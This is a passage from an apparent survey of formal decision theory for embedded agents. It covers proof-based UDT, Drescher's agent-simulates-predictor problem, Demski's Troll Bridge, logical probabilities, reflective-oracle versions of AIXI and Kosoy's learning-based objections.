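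The theorem applies only to agents that choose by consulting this oracle. An agent that could read the table directly would not need proofs or the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen restricts access to the environment because he found it hard to define UDT sensibly without some limit. With full access, one of two UDT agents might decide that the best policy for UDT is for the other agent to hand over all its resources, and wrongly expect it to do so.

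He also leaves open whether the halting assumption is necessary. Some agent might run forever on patterns of answers that never occur and still do well in every simple environment.

Transparency is the more restrictive assumption. It holds for any simple table, but it can fail when the environment contains another agent that searches for proofs. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule out that the other agent's search succeeds for every sentence. As a result, PA may be unable to prove the outcome of any action.

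## Environments that predict, prove or involve chance

The optimality results for proof-searching agents assume that the outcome depends only on the agent's outputs and that Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove what each action leads to. Either assumption can fail when the environment contains something that reasons about the agent. Chance causes a separate problem, because an action may then have no single outcome to prove.

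### An agent that can work out the prediction

In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent can run the predictor, but the predictor can't run the agent, so it relies on general reasoning about how the agent decides. Drescher derived the problem from similar Prisoner's Dilemmas that Wei Dai and others had discussed, and Slepnev published it a year later in *Example decision theory problem* under the name "agent simulates predictor".

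*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version. The predictor searches proofs of limited length in ZFC, which can prove that PA is sound. As before, 1 means taking only the opaque box and 2 means taking both.

```
def predictor():
    for proof in ZFC_proofs(max_length=N):
        if proof shows "agent() = 1": return 1
        if proof shows "agent() = 2": return 2
    return 2

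def world():
    opaque = 1000000 if predictor() == 1 else 0
    return opaque + (1000 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The agent is proof-based UDT. It searches PA proofs of any length, starting with the outcome 1,001,000 and working down.

1. The predictor's run is finite, so PA can prove what the predictor returns by writing out the run.
2. Suppose the predictor returns 1. PA proves that the opaque box is full, so it proves that taking both boxes leads to 1,001,000. The agent takes both.
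3. Suppose the predictor returns 2. PA proves that the opaque box is empty, so taking both boxes leads to 1,000 and taking one leads to nothing. The agent takes both.
4. ZFC can follow steps 1 to 3 in a short proof. If N is large enough, the predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets 1,000.

An agent whose entire code is "return 1" gets 1,000,000, because the proof that it takes one box is very short. Nesov's account of ambient control relied on the agent being unable to work out the relevant parts of the environment before deciding. Here, an agent that reasons about its environment can work out the prediction, so it treats the contents of the box as settled.

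The result changes if the two sides swap theories. Suppose the predictor searches all PA proofs and the agent searches ZFC proofs of limited length. ZFC proves that PA is sound, and the agent's run is now finite, so ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box leads to 1,000,000, and it takes one box. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* describes the same trade-off, in which one side has stronger axioms and the other has more deductive power.

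A reader of the formal version pointed out that in the failing case the agent's theory doesn't prove that the predictor's theory is consistent, so taking both boxes may be right. The reader still found it worrying that PA proves "one box leads to nothing" but not "one box leads to a million".

A defender of parametrised environments rejected the problem itself as ill-posed, because a predictor should only be able to call the agent's strategy, and this one reasons about the agent's decision theory. The environment is indeed not extensional, since an agent that takes one box after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow finds the box empty, while an agent that just runs "return 1" finds it full. But excluding such environments would exclude much ordinary prediction, since people usually predict one another from a rough understanding of how they think, not by simulating them.

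Another reader asked what happens if the agent proves that relying on any proof longer than N earns only $1,000. Proof-based UDT can't use this result, because it keeps searching regardless of what it learns about the consequences of searching. Stopping early and taking one box would work here, but an agent that always stopped early would do badly in environments where thinking longer leads to better outcomes.

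### Several agents that search for proofs

Two FairBots can prove that they cooperate with each other, but many other pairs of proof-searching agents can't predict each other. For example, a modal UDT agent that tests five first in the five-and-ten problem takes the ten, but PA can't prove this.

Now let agent A, also modal UDT, bet on B. Betting pays 2 if B takes the ten and 0 if it takes the five, and declining pays 1. If A tests betting first, the level method gives this result:

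| Level | B takes | A's action | A's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Five | Bet | 0 |
| 1 | Ten | Decline | 1 |
| 2 and above | Ten | Decline | 1 |

A bets only at level 0, where B takes the five. PA therefore proves "if A bets, it gets 0", and A declines a bet it would have won. If A tests declining first, it bets at every level from 1 up and gets 2. For an agent hard-coded to bet, PA proves neither that it gets 0 nor that it gets 2, which violates Benson-Tilsen's assumption that the environment is transparent.

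Giving A the extra axiom that PA is consistent solves this problem, because A can then prove that B takes the ten. But if each of two theories proved the other consistent, each could also prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem both would be inconsistent. A reader of Slepnev's post noted that the predictor's theory can therefore prove the agent's theory consistent only because the agent's theory doesn't do the same for the predictor's.

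Benson-Tilsen's pair of UDT agents goes wrong for another reason. One agent expects the other to hand over all its resources, but the second agent has its own utilities, and the same reasoning leads it to expect a donation from the first. Both agents use the same method with different preferences as input, so neither agent's choice determines what the other will do. Benson-Tilsen prevents this delusion by restricting what the agent can learn, but the restriction also hides most of the environment's code from the agent.

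### Troll Bridge

In Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, an agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. In the first version, the troll checks whether PA is inconsistent.

```
def world():
    if agent() == "cross":
        return -10 if PA proves "0 = 1" else 10
    return 0
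```

PA is consistent, so crossing would be safe. Take a simple agent that crosses if PA proves that crossing leads to 10, and otherwise stays. Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves P and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing leads to 10, so PA proves two different utilities for crossing.
3. PA also proves that the agent crosses, by writing out the successful search. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
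4. So if PA proves P, then P is true. (If the agent stays, P is true anyway.) PA can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.

The agent stays and gets 0. The story illustrates the environment from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, with slightly different payoffs. The problem violates the assumption that an action's results don't depend on whether the agent's reasoning is sound.

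#### Whether the reasoning is sane

Demski accepts the decision to stay, because an agent that requires proof can't prove that the bridge is safe. He objects to the belief behind the decision, because the agent is certain that there would be an explosion if it crossed, when it should be uncertain. The agent also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

One commenter thought the argument was sane when put in plain English: if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it has proved that it is consistent, so it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski agreed that the reasoning isn't obviously pathological, but compared it to choosing a move in chess. A player has to work out what a move leads to without presuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise the player might avoid a good move because it looks insane, when it looks insane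 only because the player avoids it.

The commenter replied that Troll Bridge is a rare case in which an agent can prove that an action would be insane before thinking through its consequences. He also denied that the agent is trying to control its sanity. Someone who would jump off a roof only if he could falsely prove it wise does not control whether he is insane by choosing whether to jump. This is a good answer to the charge that the agent thinks it controls arithmetic, but it does not refute the chess principle.

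Demski compares Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion, a relative of Everitt and colleagues' toxoplasmosis problem. In the smoking lesion, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, so an evidential agent refuses to smoke. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, and crossing is evidence of it. Demski concludes that proof-based agents are much like evidential ones, since both evaluate an action by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows.

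#### Weighing the risk

Demski's second version shows that an agent that uses probabilities may not cross, even though it can give the explosion a small probability. The agent gives probability zero to anything its logic refutes. It takes any action to which it assigns probability zero, which is a form of the chicken rule. Otherwise it maximises expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

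Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, and the agent crosses anyway. Staying had the higher expected utility, so only the chicken rule can have made the agent cross, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing is bad, crossing is bad, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent stays even if the explosion would lower its utility by only 0.000001, because it treats the explosion as certain.

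This troll responds to the agent's reason for crossing, so the environment is not extensional, and a defender of the agent could call it unfair. But that objection doesn't justify the agent's certainty, which comes from the proof alone and would be the same however unlikely an inconsistency seemed.

Experience doesn't necessarily help. If the agent occasionally crosses at random, the troll can count that as a dumb reason too, and the argument still holds. Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. Demski reports, without proving it, that an agent using this method may cross safely for a long time and then stop when it finds the proof. A simple trial-and-error learner that does no logical reasoning can keep crossing, provided it starts out expecting to do well.

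The chicken rule blocks ordinary spurious proofs but not this one. Dropping the rule would bring back the ordinary ones, which are much more common. Demski suggests that a full account of what would happen under untaken actions might replace the rule, or that Troll Bridge may be too hard.

### Chance and uncertainty about mathematics

Against an opponent that copies the agent's move 80% of the time, PA can prove only that cooperating leads to a utility of 2 or 0 and that defecting leads to 1 or 3, so proof-based UDT has no proof it can use to choose an action. If the 80% comes from a random device with known odds, the programmer can make the environment return expected utility. The agent then cooperates, because the expected utility is 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting.

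Many predictors have no such device. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and predict its choice with 90% accuracy. If the programmers cooperate exactly when they expect the agent to cooperate, then with the usual payoffs cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.9 · 2 = 1.8 and defecting has an expected payoff of 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 3 = 1.2.

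A deterministic program that is right in about 90% of similar cases could take the programmers' place. Whether it is right this time follows from its code and the agent's, so it is a mathematical fact that the agent hasn't worked out. To calculate an expected utility, the agent needs a probability for a mathematical statement. Standard probability theory doesn't provide one, because it gives probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every statement that contradicts a theorem. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai left these probabilities to his "mathematical intuition" subroutine.

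The agent also needs the probability of each outcome given each action. As in evidential decision theory, this probability is undefined if the action has probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail if a deterministic algorithm output something other than its actual output, and how that failure would affect other statements. They are not sure the question has a meaningful answer.

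#### True conditionals that mislead

A source of logical probabilities can mislead an agent even if it assigns high probability to truths and low probability to falsehoods. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* had once thought that such a source might be judged by this kind of accuracy. The counterexample is the environment that gives 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, with a probability function in place of the misleading adviser. If the function assigns 99% to both "action 1 leads to 1" and "action 2 leads to 5", the agent takes action 2, which makes both statements true. The function is then almost perfectly accurate, but the agent gets 5 instead of 1,000.

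The probabilities an agent assigns to conditionals can be a poor guide to action even when they obey the laws of probability. If the agent gives action 1 a probability of 0.01, it must give "agent() = 1 → world() = u" a probability of at least 0.99 for every u, because the conditional is true whenever the agent does something else. Probabilities conditional on the action avoid this problem. As long as action 1 has positive probability, an agent that knows the code is certain of getting 1,000 if it takes that action.

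But the agent in the probabilistic version of Troll Bridge also uses conditional probabilities, and it still refuses to cross. Drescher suspected that an updateless agent would need to meet some condition beyond coherence, meaning agreement with the laws of probability. Another participant in the 2010 discussion thought that proving that such an agent works would require too many assumptions about its mathematical intuition, assumptions that human intuition doesn't satisfy.

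### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

Hutter's agent AIXI considers every computable environment, but none of them can contain another AIXI, because AIXI is not computable. A halting oracle doesn't solve this problem, because it answers questions only about ordinary programs, not about programs that consult it.

A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that consult it. When it is queried about whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, it answers correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, and so would always answering no. If the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability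 exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes how researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used such an oracle to build a version of AIXI that is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. An environment can therefore contain other agents of the same kind. Agents that share the oracle can query it for the probability of each other's actions, without having to prove that each other's logic is consistent.

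Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. At least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers. This suggests a way to approximate the agent, although no one can tell in general when the guesses have settled. The agent still has unlimited computing power, which they consider a serious limitation.

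#### Predicting one's own actions

A more direct way to put AIXI inside its environment is to treat its actions as part of the data it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter's "joint AIXI" uses programs that generate the whole history, including actions and perceptions, and gives more weight to shorter ones. A program also gains weight when it predicts the agent's actions well, so the actions become evidence about the world, as in evidential decision theory.

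This can prevent the agent from learning a trivial environment, such as one in which each perception repeats the action before it. Wyeth and Hutter show that, for some sequences of actions in this environment, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the resulting perceptions falls towards zero as the history grows. Standard AIXI does not fail in this way. In the proof, however, an adversary chooses the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. If joint AIXI's probabilities are rescaled to sum to one at each step, it learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions.

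*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. Its agent considers "universes", each describing both the agent and everything around it, much as a constant program does. The agent's prior favours simpler universes and covers a class that includes every computable one. The reflective oracle ensures that the true universe is in this class even when that universe contains several such agents, so their predictions of one another can be consistent.

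In this framework, nobody has to mark the copies of the agent. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same code can describe both, so the prior gives it a higher probability. The agent can then treat its choice to cooperate as evidence that a similar agent will cooperate, which allows two copies to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This also works when the agents are only partly similar, a case that proof search handles badly.

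Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs about the universe. This guarantee is limited because the agents' predictions become accurate only for the history they actually generate. An agent can keep a wrong belief about an action it never takes, and may avoid the action because of that belief. The agents also reason evidentially, so anyone who thinks the agent in the toxoplasmosis problem should pet the kitten will object to their reasoning on the same grounds.

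### Kosoy's objection

In a comment on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden 2019), Vanessa Kosoy argues that learning and deciding can't be treated as separate problems, because a type of world model is meaningful only if it comes with an algorithm for learning models of that type. She therefore objects to decision theories that take the environment as given and leave out how the agent came to believe in it.

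An agent in Newcomb's problem needs some reason to believe that the predictor is accurate. Kosoy says that any reinforcement learning algorithm that plays repeatedly will learn to take one box, because doing so earns more money. In the model it learns, taking one box causes the million to appear, although physically it doesn't.

The claim is too broad as stated. Bell and colleagues' learners can settle only on taking both boxes, because their predictor responds to the policy, not the action drawn from it. Kosoy's argument works if the forecast matches the action in each round. But the difference between the two predictors supports her wider point, since what an agent can learn depends on how the prediction enters its data.

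Kosoy's own approach uses incomplete models, which describe some parts of the world and leave the rest open. The agent looks for a policy with a good guaranteed payoff. In a repeated blackmail problem, a letter may arrive, the agent pays or refuses, and termites then may or may not infest its house, at cost c. In one model, termites come with probability p whatever happens, so refusing to pay guarantees an average payoff of at least −pc. In another model, equally consistent with the agent's observations, paying prevents termites. But this model leaves open whether a letter will arrive, so it guarantees only −c, and the agent learns to refuse.

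Counterfactual mugging is harder for this approach, because the agent can't observe how the predictor responds to what the agent would have done in a case that didn't occur. If the agent can make public commitments in advance, it can test how the predictor responds to them. Demski, who agrees that learning and deciding belong together, worried that an agent might make a stupid commitment before it knew enough. Kosoy replied that commitments should expire, and that she isn't convinced every sophisticated agent has to solve the mugging.

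Kosoy divides "agent simulates predictor" into two cases. A weak predictor that learns from the agent's past choices will eventually fill the box if the agent keeps taking only that box, so the agent learns to take one box. If the predictor analyses only the agent's source code, the agent learns to take both. She doubts that the second case is a fair test. She once joked about a "predictor" whose only line of code is "return DEFECT", with a comment that it defects only because it knows the agent will.

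Demski pressed Kosoy on agents that care much more about the present than the future. Such an agent may take both boxes because the extra money now outweighs a full box later, and Kosoy thinks it should. Demski replied that a predictor with access to the agent's code might be right even in the first round, so an agent that predictably takes one box would earn more immediately. The same argument applies to the last such problem an agent expects to face, where future rounds give it no reason to take one box and even a weak predictor can predict that it will take both. On Kosoy's approach, the agent would still need to have learned from somewhere that the predictor can predict its choice.
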